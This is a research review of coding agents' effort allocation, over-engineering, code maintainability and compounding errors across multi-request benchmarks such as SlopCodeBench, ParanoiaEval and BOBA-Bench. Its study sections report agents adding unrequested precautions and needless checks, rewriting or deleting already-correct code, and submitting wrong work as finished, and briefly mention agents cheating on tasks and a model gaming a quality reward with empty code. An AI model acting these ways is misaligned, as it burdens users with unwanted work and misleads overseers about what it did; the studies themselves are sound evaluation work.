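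Agents do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem and progress has a clear score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and measured how efficiently they chose experiments, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), but all of it is above the human level. Poor allocation of effort is therefore not a general weakness of agents. The evidence for it is strongest where they have to decide for themselves what is worth doing or when the work is good enough.

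Training may explain part of the contrast. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has improved coding and mathematics because programs can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

### Setting priorities and stopping runs

A supervisor can prevent the formatter mistake with very little work. The shop's developer could write: "Profile the report first and show me the slowest parts. Leave anything under 10% of the running time alone. Stop when the report takes less than 40 minutes." The profile would take the developer a minute to read. The 10% rule follows from Amdahl's law, since speeding up a part below that limit can't save more than a tenth of the running time. The 40-minute target requires the agent to continue after its first improvement if the report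 is still too slow. Some teams already write general instructions of this kind. The rule files that Dong and colleagues analysed include instructions to learn how the project works before acting and to break large jobs into small, checkable steps.

While the agent runs, a developer can ask for evidence that it has found the right cause before it makes another repair. Deciding whether to stop the run and start again is harder. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) describes an agent that has used 20,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process, out of a budget of 75,000. A new attempt would have only 55,000 left and would lose everything the agent had learned about the code. Restarting makes sense only if the new attempt is more likely to succeed with those 55,000 tokens than the current one.

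A lack of recent progress is a weak reason to stop a run. Zheng and colleagues found that after a long stretch without improvement, another improvement was less likely to come soon, but was no smaller when it came. Its size depended on how far the run was from the scores other runs had reached. Moving time from a run that was still working to a fresh attempt lowered the final score by more than five points on both benchmarks.

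Not letting an agent stop early may be more useful. When Zheng and colleagues recalculated the recorded results as if a new run had started whenever an agent quit, scores rose by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 points on FrontierSWE within the same time limit. In a small pilot, *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) found that a new session could achieve further speed-ups when it began with a written summary of the previous one.

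A program can restart an agent without a person's help, but it helps to know how much improvement is still possible. Zheng and colleagues estimated this from other models' runs on the same task, which ordinary projects rarely have. The shop's developer might instead know that a similar query used to take five minutes, and so an agent that has brought it down to 60 minutes is far from finished. None of these experiments included a human supervisor, so they don't show how often real developers would judge this correctly.

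### Cheap parallel attempts

Poor allocation matters less when attempts are cheap and a program can pick the best result. Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of working on the database query rather than the formatter. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one works on the query is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The shop can time all five versions of the report and keep the fastest one whose figures match the original's. Even if the other four runs are wasted, they may cost less than the developer's time to supervise a single run.

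Multiple attempts help only if they differ. If every copy of the same model is drawn to the formatter's clumsy code, five runs are hardly better than one. Splitting a fixed budget can also leave each attempt too little time for a long task. On FrontierSWE, letting each run continue until the agent quit before starting another scored 9.6 points higher than the best split of the same working time among separate runs.

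Parallel attempts don't help if the task isn't worth doing. All five agents could speed up the code that produces a report nobody reads, and timing their versions would only show which is fastest. If they work on an issue that somebody has already fixed, the project may receive five duplicate pull requests, which also take up reviewers' time.

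## Over-engineering and code that becomes harder to maintain

Over-engineering means adding more code, generality or safeguards than a project needs. An agent may do this when it puts too much effort into a small request. Hidden tests rarely detect over-engineering because the extra code usually works.

### A ten-line job

The shop's accountant wants a spreadsheet file of each day's orders, which takes about ten lines:

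```python
import csv
from shop.orders import orders_on

def export_orders(day, path):
    with open(path, "w", newline="") as file:
        rows = csv.writer(file)
        rows.writerow(["order", "customer", "total"])
        for order in orders_on(day):
            rows.writerow([order.id, order.customer, order.total])
```

The agent instead writes 240 lines in five files. They form a small export framework, in which a settings file chooses between three file formats. This part writes one order:

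```python
class CsvExporter(BaseExporter):
    def write_order(self, order):
        if order is None or order.id is None:
            return
        self.rows.writerow(
            [order.id, order.customer, format_money(order.total)])
```

The accountant gets the right file, but each addition costs something later:

- The framework makes changes slower. If the accountant asks for a column with the sales tax, a developer has to work out how the five files fit together, then update two formats that nobody uses.
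- The check for a missing order number covers a case that can't occur, because the shop's database refuses such orders. If a later change lets them in, the check will silently leave them out of the accounts. The short version would have written a row with a visible gap.
- The function format_money repeats one that the shop already uses for invoices. When somebody changes how invoices round prices, the exported totals will no longer match them.

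Wang and colleagues count a patch as over-engineered if it adds classes, settings, wrappers or code for possible future needs that the developers' own fix did not need. This definition works on a benchmark, where there is a human fix to compare against. The shop doesn't have one, so someone has to judge whether 240 lines are too many.

Many working solutions fail that kind of judgement. Senior SWE-Bench measures how often agents' solutions work and how often they also meet standards of taste and design. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.5 produced working solutions to 56.8% of the tasks but tasteful ones to only 15.9%. Fable 5 produced working solutions to 46.5% and tasteful ones to 29.1%. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* leave out five tasks because agents had cheated. On the remaining tasks, Opus 5.5 leads with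 39.3% tasteful solutions, compared with 34.7% for Fable 5.

### What the measures count

Studies of many projects usually rely on automatic measures of code quality. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. Cognitive complexity is meant to measure how hard code is to follow, so it gives more points to nested decisions. Three "if" statements in a row add three points, but three inside one another add six. Static-analysis tools check code without running it and flag suspicious patterns, such as an unused variable. Duplication is the share of lines that repeat other lines in the project.

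These measures can mislead in both directions. Code that calculates sales tax may be complex because the tax rules are, and a warning can concern anything from a security hole to a naming habit. The measures also detect needless generality less well than tangled code. The shop's export framework would score quite well because it consists of many short functions with few decisions each. The impossible check adds only a point or two, and a duplication detector may miss format_money if its lines differ from those of the invoice function.

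### Projects that adopted agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) estimates how agents change open-source projects over several months. It dates adoption from a project's first pull request from an agent, and matches each adopting project with similar projects that had not adopted agents. It then compares how the two groups changed over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if complexity grew by 50% in the adopters and by 11% in the matched projects, the estimated effect would be 1.50/1.11 − 1, or about 35%.

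This removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a general rise in activity on GitHub. It gives the effect of agents only if the two groups would otherwise have developed alike. Agarwal and colleagues also separated projects that were new to AI from those that had already used an AI code editor:

| Average change after adoption | New to AI (401 projects) | Already used an AI editor (117 projects) |
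|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36.3% | +3.1%* |
| Lines added | +76.6% | −6.3%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +17.7% | +19.0%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Duplicated lines, as a share of the code | +7.9%* | −0.9%* |

\* Could be due to chance.

Only the projects new to AI became faster, but complexity rose in both groups. The projects that already used an AI editor were also more popular and received more pull requests. Their maintainers may have merged agents' work more cautiously, so earlier AI use may not be why they gained no speed.

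The complexity estimate for that group is also less certain than it looks. Complexity was already unusually high two months before adoption, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, so something other than the agents may have started the rise.

An earlier study of Cursor, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), found a similar rise in complexity. It compared 806 projects that adopted the editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. A further analysis linked both increases to slower development afterwards.

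A developer using Cursor sits in the editor while the agent works, whereas many of the agents in the later study worked separately and submitted pull requests. Complexity still rose about as much in the Cursor projects. This is only weak evidence that close supervision doesn't keep code simple, because the models and projects differed and neither study measured how carefully people checked the code. All three researchers on the later study had also worked on the Cursor study and reused most of its method, so any flaw in the method could affect both.

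### Agents that extend their own code

The adoption studies mix agents' work with people's, but *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents build on their own code with no human help. "Slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality output. The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total.

In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for text patterns. Later checkpoints require support for JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. The agent starts each checkpoint with only the new request and its existing code, and doesn't know what later checkpoints will require. If it scattered Python-specific rules throughout the first version, it has to rewrite much of the program to support the other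 languages.

Hidden tests check whether the program works. To score the code itself, the benchmark gives every function a mass, where C is its cyclomatic complexity and L its number of lines:

mass = C × √L

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with C above 10. Suppose a program has one function with C = 12 and 100 lines, and ten functions with C = 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 120 and the ten small ones have 12 each, 120 in total, so erosion is 0.5. The cut-off makes the score easy to change. Moving two decisions from the large function into a new one would lower the large function's C to 10 and erosion to zero, even if the code were no easier to understand.

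The other score, verbosity, is the share of lines that repeat other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a hand-written loop where Python has a built-in function.

Between the first and last checkpoint, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints because the agent kept adding nearly identical branches for each new command-line option.

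Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 open-source Python repositories in the same way. Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the repositories. Erosion also rose in 53% of the repositories, so decline isn't unique to agents. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in agents' code, but each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a human commit may change only a few lines, so the difference in averages is better evidence than the difference in growth rates.

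Newer models have improved on verbosity more than on erosion. These are some of the results in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which includes models released after the original study:

| Model and effort setting | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
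| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 | $0.91 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |

Astra's best run passed only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5's. Its code was slightly less verbose than the average for the human repositories, but its erosion was well above theirs. More effort made code cleaner but not reliably more correct. At the extra-high setting, Opus 5.5 cost about four times as much and had much lower erosion, but it passed slightly fewer checkpoints.

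Written instructions can also make the code cleaner. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, the average erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But it also passed fewer checkpoints, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. Across the models they tested, such instructions improved the initial code but had little effect on how quickly it got worse.

The benchmark does not test what happens when a developer reviews the code between checkpoints. It shows that unsupervised agents' code tends to deteriorate, but not how much of that deterioration a reviewer would prevent.

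### HumanLayer's abandoned codebase

HumanLayer, a small developer-tools company, saw its own code deteriorate in much the same way. Its founder, Horthy (2026), says in *Harness Engineering is not Enough* that the company stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025. Three months later, something broke that the agents couldn't fix. The website was down, and people had to search for the cause in code they had stopped reading.

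The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. For three or four months, HumanLayer supervised its agents lightly and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. The system grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, with four processes that communicated in several different ways, before the team abandoned all of it.

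HumanLayer has a commercial interest in stories about agents ruining code. It sells a coding environment that it says lets teams work two to three times faster "without AI slopping up your codebase", according to *HumanLayer*, its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator. The experiment also began with 2025 models, and the team deliberately left bad code in place, which a team that wanted unsupervised development to succeed would not have done.

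StrongDM reached the opposite conclusion and relies on its scenarios instead of code review. Better verification may explain why one company continued and the other stopped. But scenarios check what the software does, so an export framework with two unused formats would still pass them. Both accounts also come from the companies themselves, with no common measure of the resulting code.

### Three products with different supervision

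An outside firm did apply one measure to several products. The Software Improvement Group's *Agentic AI in software engineering works best with a human* (2026) rated three systems from one to five stars by comparing their code with a database of more than 30,000 others:

| System | Human involvement | Maintainability | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastRender, Cursor's experimental browser | Agents wrote the code with little human involvement | 1.1 | 2.2 |
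| Claude's C compiler | A researcher built the tests, and agents did most of the rest | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant | People set the structure and decided what to merge | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The firm recommends four stars for a new system and compares anything below two to old software that is slow and risky to change. By that standard, the two systems that agents built mostly alone scored badly when they were only weeks old. Even OpenClaw fell short of the target for maintainability.

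The ranking matches the amount of human involvement, but with only one product at each of the three levels of supervision, other differences between the products could explain the scores. A browser or a compiler may be much harder to structure than an assistant that connects existing services. FastRender and the compiler were also short experiments, while OpenClaw is a product in use whose contributors have reason to keep it tidy. A proper test would have agents build the same product several times with and without a human architect.

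The Software Improvement Group nevertheless claims that the differences have little to do with the agents' capabilities. The company sells Sigrid, the code-analysis platform that produced the ratings, and recommends the platform at the end of the article. The ratings also cover only the structure of the code. OpenClaw scored best even though it had contained a flaw, later fixed, that let a malicious website take control of it.

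### Why agents overbuild

Researchers have tested several possible causes of unnecessary checks, but few causes of unnecessary frameworks. The best evidence concerns vague requests. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 pairs of programming tasks that differed in a single fact. In one version, that fact made a precaution unnecessary, for example because any lost data would be easy to regenerate. The other version removed or reversed the fact. The request never directly told the agent to skip the precaution.

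Across eight models, agents took a precaution in 48.4% of runs when they were not given the fact that made it unnecessary, and in 24.2% when they were. The effect depended on the kind of fact. When the request stated how much checking the task needed, excessive checking fell from 78.5% of runs to 26.4%. Giving agents facts that showed a failure could not happen reduced needless protection only from 39.2% to 30.2%. Telling them that someone or something else was already responsible for a check made almost no difference.

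Facts of the last two kinds were mostly in the repository rather than the request. Agents often had this information and took the precaution anyway, which suggests that missing context is only part of the problem. In the shop's export, the database rules already show that every order has a number. Stating this in the request would probably do more to prevent the useless check than leaving the agent to find it.

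Unnecessary precautions hardly affect test scores. Of the runs that included a precaution despite evidence that it was unnecessary, 92.7% still completed the task. But when 20 developers rated successful runs, they would have accepted only 38% of those with unnecessary precautions without changes, compared with 78% of the others.

The wording of a request can also imply that the code has a problem. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code unnecessarily in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and removed the whole feature in the other 20%. When the agents worked with an external checker that reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. The sample of pull requests is small, but a clear signal that the work was finished made a large difference.

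Requests can't fully explain these problems, because models behave very differently on identical tasks. In ParanoiaEval, Opus 5 took unnecessary precautions in 58.7% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 11.2%, although both worked in Claude Code. SlopCodeBench found that Opus 4.6 tended to copy and paste code, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction. How companies train these models must also contribute.

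Horthy blames training in which a model attempts programming problems and developers reward the attempts that pass tests, so a clumsy solution earns as much as a clean one. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu et al., 2026) tested part of this explanation. In training runs of a small model, attempts with excessive checking succeeded 97.8% of the time and the others 96.5%, so rewarding success did not discourage excessive checking.

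Adding a penalty for excessive checking did not help either. On tasks that set no limit on checking, every attempt in about seven in ten groups received the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from those groups. The researchers then trained the model at the step where it began to check too much, and the rate of excessive checking fell from 70.3% to 58.9%. Training at random steps lowered it only to 67.7%.

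These results support Horthy's claim that ordinary rewards fail to discourage excess work, but they don't show that such rewards create the habit. Most of the excess work was repeated testing, which takes time but adds no code, so the experiment provides little evidence about why agents build frameworks.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of attempts to improve AI-written code, found no well-documented study that rewarded models for maintainable code and then measured maintainability independently. It describes an experiment in which a model rewarded only for quality learned to produce empty code or comments, which contain nothing to criticise.

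Horthy also argues that agents imitate bad code they find in a repository, so each poor decision makes the next more likely. This is plausible, but it is a guess. Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated instruction files showed that agents can follow existing code closely when told to, but it did not show that messy code makes them write more of it. Researchers could test Horthy's claim by giving agents clean and messy versions of the same project and scoring only the new code.

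### If agents do the maintenance

Most rules for maintainable code exist to help people read it. If agents will make all future changes, a confusing export framework may not be a problem for the shop.

An experiment in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) partly supports this. Trivedi created pairs of repositories with the same behaviour and architecture but different cognitive complexity and numbers of warnings. Over 660 runs, Claude Code succeeded equally often on the clean and messy versions, but on the clean ones it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and reopened files 34% less often. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells code-quality tools and would presumably have welcomed a difference in success rates.

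Weaker models seem to depend more on clean code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) uses CodeHealth, a score for how easily people can maintain code. When reorganising code, medium-sized models broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code, but Claude Code showed no significant difference. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) found that AI tools wrote better tests for healthy code, but says larger models might do substantially better on unhealthy code.

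Messy code may make agents more expensive to use. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 465 pull requests by agents and linked code health to the number of tokens used to review them. However, its main analysis did not adjust for the size of the files that agents had to read. Earlier research summarised in the paper did adjust for file length, and found that unhealthy files needed more tokens in Java and C++ but hardly any more in Python.

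If cheaper runs are the only benefit, cleaning code by hand will rarely be worth it. If cleaner code cut agent costs by 7.5%, a team that spends $10,000 a month on agents would save about $750 a month. That pays for a little over eight hours of a developer's time at $90 an hour. An agent could do the cleaning for less, as long as it didn't break anything.

But Trivedi kept the architecture the same in each pair, so the experiment doesn't cover unnecessary frameworks or HumanLayer's four processes. Agents may cope well with a messy function and still struggle when one change affects five files. Agent-written code doesn't have to cause such trouble. On BOBA-Bench, verified code from agents was nearly as good a base for further work as human code. The Cursor projects that He and colleagues studied slowed down as complexity rose, but people still worked on them, so the slowdown doesn't show how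 agents would have done alone.

Even if agents do nearly all the maintenance, they may get stuck and need a person to take over, as happened at HumanLayer. The shop could discard a prototype and start again, but the export feeds its accounts, so somebody may have to work out from those 240 lines why an order is missing.

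## How one unnoticed mistake affects later work

Suppose the shop's export occasionally leaves out an order, and nobody has noticed. The developer then asks an agent for a monthly sales-tax report that adds up the daily files. Even if the new code is correct, the tax total will be too low. If the shop later asks for a chart comparing the months, that will be wrong too. The agent has no reason to doubt the export, because an agent reported it as finished in an earlier run.

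*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures how often agents make unnoticed mistakes when nobody checks the work between requests, and how much those mistakes harm the work on later requests. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, also tests whether later work suffers because an agent wrote the earlier code or because that code contains a mistake.

### Twenty requests without feedback

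Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, took the requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They looked for changes to both the code and its tests, and kept a change only if the new tests failed on the old code and passed on the new code. A language model, usually Claude, then wrote a specification from those tests. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, or 5,600 requests in total.

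Each request starts a new conversation. The agent doesn't remember earlier ones, but it can read the project's history. It receives the specification and the project as the previous request left it, then edits and tests the code until it decides to submit. A separate program then runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never sees the results, and the next request follows whether or not the code works.

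Ten models attempted every chain eight times. Cuadron and Gupta scored each attempt in two ways. The final-state measure asks whether the project passes all the hidden tests after request 20. The strict measure also requires that every request passed when the agent submitted it and that nothing that worked ever broke. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Correct after request 20 | No miss or regression at any point | Attempts with a regression | Requests completed |
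|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 75.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 73.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 66.2% |
| Average of all ten | 51.4% | 39.6% | 35.2% | 74.1% |

Opus 5.5 did best of the ten models and Opus 4.8 worst. On average, about half of the attempts ended with correct code, and just under 40% did so without a single miss or regression. Four of the models also worked on 58 of the chains in three other harnesses, including Codex's, but completed no more of them than in the original harness.

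As on METR's tasks, retrying helped less than the average success rate suggests, because some chains are much harder than others. On 71% of chains, at least one of the eight attempts succeeded. When two models both failed on the same chain, they first failed at the same request in 45% of cases, compared with 5% expected by chance, so a team that switches to another model will often get stuck at the same place.

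### From 95% of requests to 40% of chains

Agents succeed at about 95% of new requests when all the earlier requests in a project have passed their tests. This rate seems to conflict with the table, where models completed only 66% to 84% of the requests in their chains.

Most of the difference arises because the benchmark counts a request as completed only if the agent also fixes any tests still failing from earlier requests. An agent that gets request 6 wrong and never repairs it gets no credit for requests 7 to 20, even if it does the new work correctly. In the models' first attempts, only 8.6% of requests introduced a new failure, while another 18.3% counted as incomplete solely because an older failure remained. The 66–84% range depends heavily on how long mistakes stay in the code.

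A low failure rate is still enough to spoil most chains. If an agent fails a share *p* of its requests, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

When a chain had no earlier failures, the ten models failed about 4.5% of requests on average. At that rate, the chance of passing all 20 requests is 0.955^20, or about 0.40, which is close to the average on the strict measure. For individual models, the same formula overestimates first-attempt results by only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points.

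Small differences between models therefore grow over a chain. Opus 5.5 failed about 2.8% of requests in chains that were still clean, and Opus 4.8 failed about 6%. The formula predicts that Opus 5.5 would complete 20 requests without a failure 57% of the time, and Opus 4.8 29% of the time. To have a 90% chance of doing so, an agent could fail only about one request in 190. Every model's failure rate was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five.

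The formula fits the strict measure because a single failure rules out a clean run, whatever happens afterwards. It doesn't fit the final-state measure, which also counts chains that the agent broke and later repaired. About 40% of chains stay clean, and roughly a fifth of the other 60% are fully correct again by the end. That gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 52%, close to the observed 51%.

Agents fix a minority of their mistakes without being told about them. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the first attempts, 27% later passed again, typically within one or two requests. A mistake that lasts longer than that will probably still be there at the end.

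### Testing who wrote the code and whether it worked

The compounding formula assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. In the chains, earlier failures did seem to make new ones more likely. Agents introduced new failures in 6.6% of requests that started from code with no failing tests, and in 15.8% of those that started from code with an earlier failure. The earlier mistake might cause the new failures, agents might write code that is hard to build on even when it works, or the later requests might be harder.

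Cuadron and Gupta tested the effect of authorship by giving agents the same request on two versions of a project. The developers had written the code for all the earlier requests in one version, while the agent had written it in the other, retrying until every request passed its tests. Across 11 models, agents did on average one percentage point worse on their own code. Results ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, and only three models had a gap that chance would not easily explain.

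This is reassuring about agents' code, but the test covers only points that the agent eventually reached with working code, which came from 118 to 131 of the 140 projects, depending on the model. It also covers at most a few months or years of a small project's growth, compressed into fewer than 20 requests. The tangled functions that Orlanski and colleagues measured in SlopCodeBench might take longer to hinder an agent.

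An undetected mistake did far more harm. For five models, Cuadron and Gupta took cases where the agent had submitted faulty work as finished, then gave it the next request as if nothing were wrong. To avoid counting the old mistake twice, they counted only failures of the new request's own tests. The average failure rate was about 27%, compared with 9% when the previous work had passed.

Part of that difference arises because difficult requests tend to come together. To remove this effect, Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same later requests on the developers' own code:

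| Failure rate on the next request | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a request that passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After an undetected mistake | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Same requests, on the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Increase on the faulty code, compared with the developers' | 8.7 points | 15.0 points | 19.4 points |

Harder requests explained about half of Fable 5's original 18-point gap, and the rest could be due to chance. They explained none of Kimi K3's gap. Two of the models ran with different settings on the developers' code, so the comparison is imperfect. But an increase of 9 to 19 points is much larger than the one-point effect of building on an agent's working code, so the mistake itself is the more likely cause.

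Even when the next request did not change the faulty code, the increase was still 14 to 26 points, although these estimates rest on few cases and are very imprecise. This effect is plausible because code can depend on the output of other code. The shop's tax report, for example, reads the export's files, so a mistake in the export can affect the report even if the export's code stays the same.

The problem also doesn't seem to come from what the agent remembers. Cuadron and Gupta tested three models on the same faulty code, both continuing the old conversation and starting a new one. Starting a new conversation made no clear difference for two of the models and slightly increased failures for Fable 5. By contrast, when an outside message led an agent to repair the mistake, the next request failed about as rarely as on code that had been correct all along.

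Agents also failed more often as mistakes accumulated. With no unfixed mistake in the code, they failed 8% to 12% of later requests. With one, they failed 13% to 22%, and with two, 28% to 39%. Some of this rise must come from difficult projects, where agents make more mistakes anyway. Cuadron and Gupta controlled for difficulty only for a single mistake.

### Four kinds of error

A language model read the record of each of the 4,787 requests that failed in the first attempts and labelled the cause. Cuadron and Gupta group the agents' errors into four kinds:

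- **Breaking something that worked:** The agent builds the new feature but damages behaviour that the request did not ask it to change. This accounts for 28% of all failures and 44% of the first failures in a chain.
- **Leaving something out:** The agent does not implement part of the specification (14%).
- **Getting the logic wrong:** The new code gives the wrong result, or is correct but never runs in the situation that the tests check (18%).
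- **Trusting its own tests:** The agent tests its work, sees the tests pass and submits code that is still wrong.

The last of these overlaps with the others because it explains how an agent can miss its own mistake. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, yet submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, barely less than the 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that misreads a request will often write the same misreading into its test. In a separate experiment, agents that reviewed finished code were also poor at telling whether it was correct.

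One case from Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, shows how an agent can undo its own work. Request 8 asked for three decorators, short lines above a function that change how the program treats it. Two of them had to turn a function into a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol built this correctly. Request 9 asked for a way to combine the three decorators on one function.

In its new conversation, the agent read the project's history and saw that the decorators had only just appeared. It concluded that "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned them. The combined form worked, and all 41 tests it ran passed. But the two decorators no longer created a command when used alone, so two hidden tests from request 8 failed.

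When the first failure in a chain of requests was a regression, it broke something from an earlier request in that chain 85% of the time. The most recent request affected was typically three back, and in about a third of cases it was at least five back. In 38.5% of first failures, the new feature passed all its tests and only older behaviour broke, so a developer who tried only the new feature would have accepted the change.

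### How far the results apply

The projects in BOBA-Bench are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of their first chains, and nearly all are written mainly in Python. Larger systems have more parts that a change can break, but they often also have more tests, so it isn't clear whether their chains would fail more or less often.

The 20 requests in a chain also don't always build on the one before. Of the requests after the first, about 73% use a function, class or module that an earlier request introduced, but in the median chain the longest sequence of requests that build on one another this way has only six links. An early mistake therefore doesn't necessarily affect all the later work.

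Models wrote the benchmark's specifications, and flaws in the benchmark probably caused some of the failures. Three models from different companies had to agree that each specification contained enough information, but no person has reviewed them all. The labelling model flagged a possible problem with the specification or tests in a third of the failed requests. A second model reran those cases and confirmed a problem in 795 of them, or one in six of all failures. If such problems also caused one in six first failures, the corrected failure rate would be about 3.75% per request, and 47% of chains would have no failures instead of 40%, so more than half would still contain at least one.

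These labels are uncertain. In an earlier round, two models gave the same label to only 55% of the failures they both examined. Few of the tests were impossible to pass, since in nearly all of the 4,787 cases another model or attempt passed the same request when it started from correct code.

A more important limitation is that the agents worked without the tests that a well-run project would have accumulated. The hidden tests for each request were never added to the repository, and agents were told not to modify tests. When the agent in the Cleo project redesigned the decorators, it had no test from request 8 to check its changes against. In many teams, the developer would have saved that test with the feature.

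In one version of the authorship experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the project. GPT-5.6 Sol's and Fable 5's success rates on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. Part of the gain came from clues in the tests about names and conventions that the next hidden tests expected. The gain is still large, since agents fail only about 6% of requests to begin with. Unsupervised agents would probably complete more chains in projects that keep a thorough set of tests.

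The hidden tests don't check whether the code is simple or follows a team's rules, so 51% may overstate how many of the finished projects a team would want to keep.

### Other benchmarks of successive changes

Other benchmarks from 2026 also find that agents do much worse on a series of changes than on single ones, but none separates the causes as clearly. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 development goals reconstructed from the histories of seven open-source projects in five programming languages. The agent works through each project's goals in dependency order, building on its own earlier code. The best models scored over 80% when each goal started from the developers' code, but no model scored above 38% in continuous work. No agent fully achieved more than about 13% of the goals.

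That score combines two measures. Recall, *R*, is the share of the required new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision, *P*, is the share of all the tests it changes that go from failing to passing, rather than the other way round. The score is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For example, an agent that gets 16 of 20 new tests to pass but breaks 48 old ones has a recall of 80% and a precision of 25%, ignoring a small correction that the benchmark applies. Its score is 38%, although most of the new feature works. Each goal comes with an average of 6,218 tests of existing behaviour, so one faulty shared function could break dozens of them.

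Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a fairly steady pace while regressions accumulated. This fits BOBA-Bench, where damage to working code was the most common first failure. As in BOBA-Bench's count of completed requests, an unrepaired mistake can lower the score at one goal after another. The fall from 80% to 38% therefore doesn't mean agents became half as good at new work. The strongest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, so newer agents may do better.

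*Multi-step SWE* uses much larger steps. Each of its 69 tasks has five to 15 steps, and each step has a budget of two to four hours, though agents often stopped before using it all. One task, for example, takes a Lua interpreter through five versions of the language. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of the tasks, and no model completed more tasks.

Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. The effect appears far larger than the one BOBA-Bench found, but much of the difference may have other causes. A failed step is a sign of a hard task, and most steps retest earlier behaviour, so an unfixed mistake can automatically make the next step fail. The researchers have not yet run each step starting from correct code, which would show how much of the difference comes from the mistake itself.

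The results also suggest that tasks vary greatly in difficulty. If Opus 5.5 had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each step, it would complete a typical eight-step task only about 1% of the time. It completed 18.5% of tasks, so its successes must be concentrated in tasks it handles well from start to finish. Performance work was the easiest kind of task for the nine models, which together succeeded in 15.0% of attempts. Their success rate was 2.9% on version upgrades, where an agent has to change some of the behaviour it built earlier and keep the rest.

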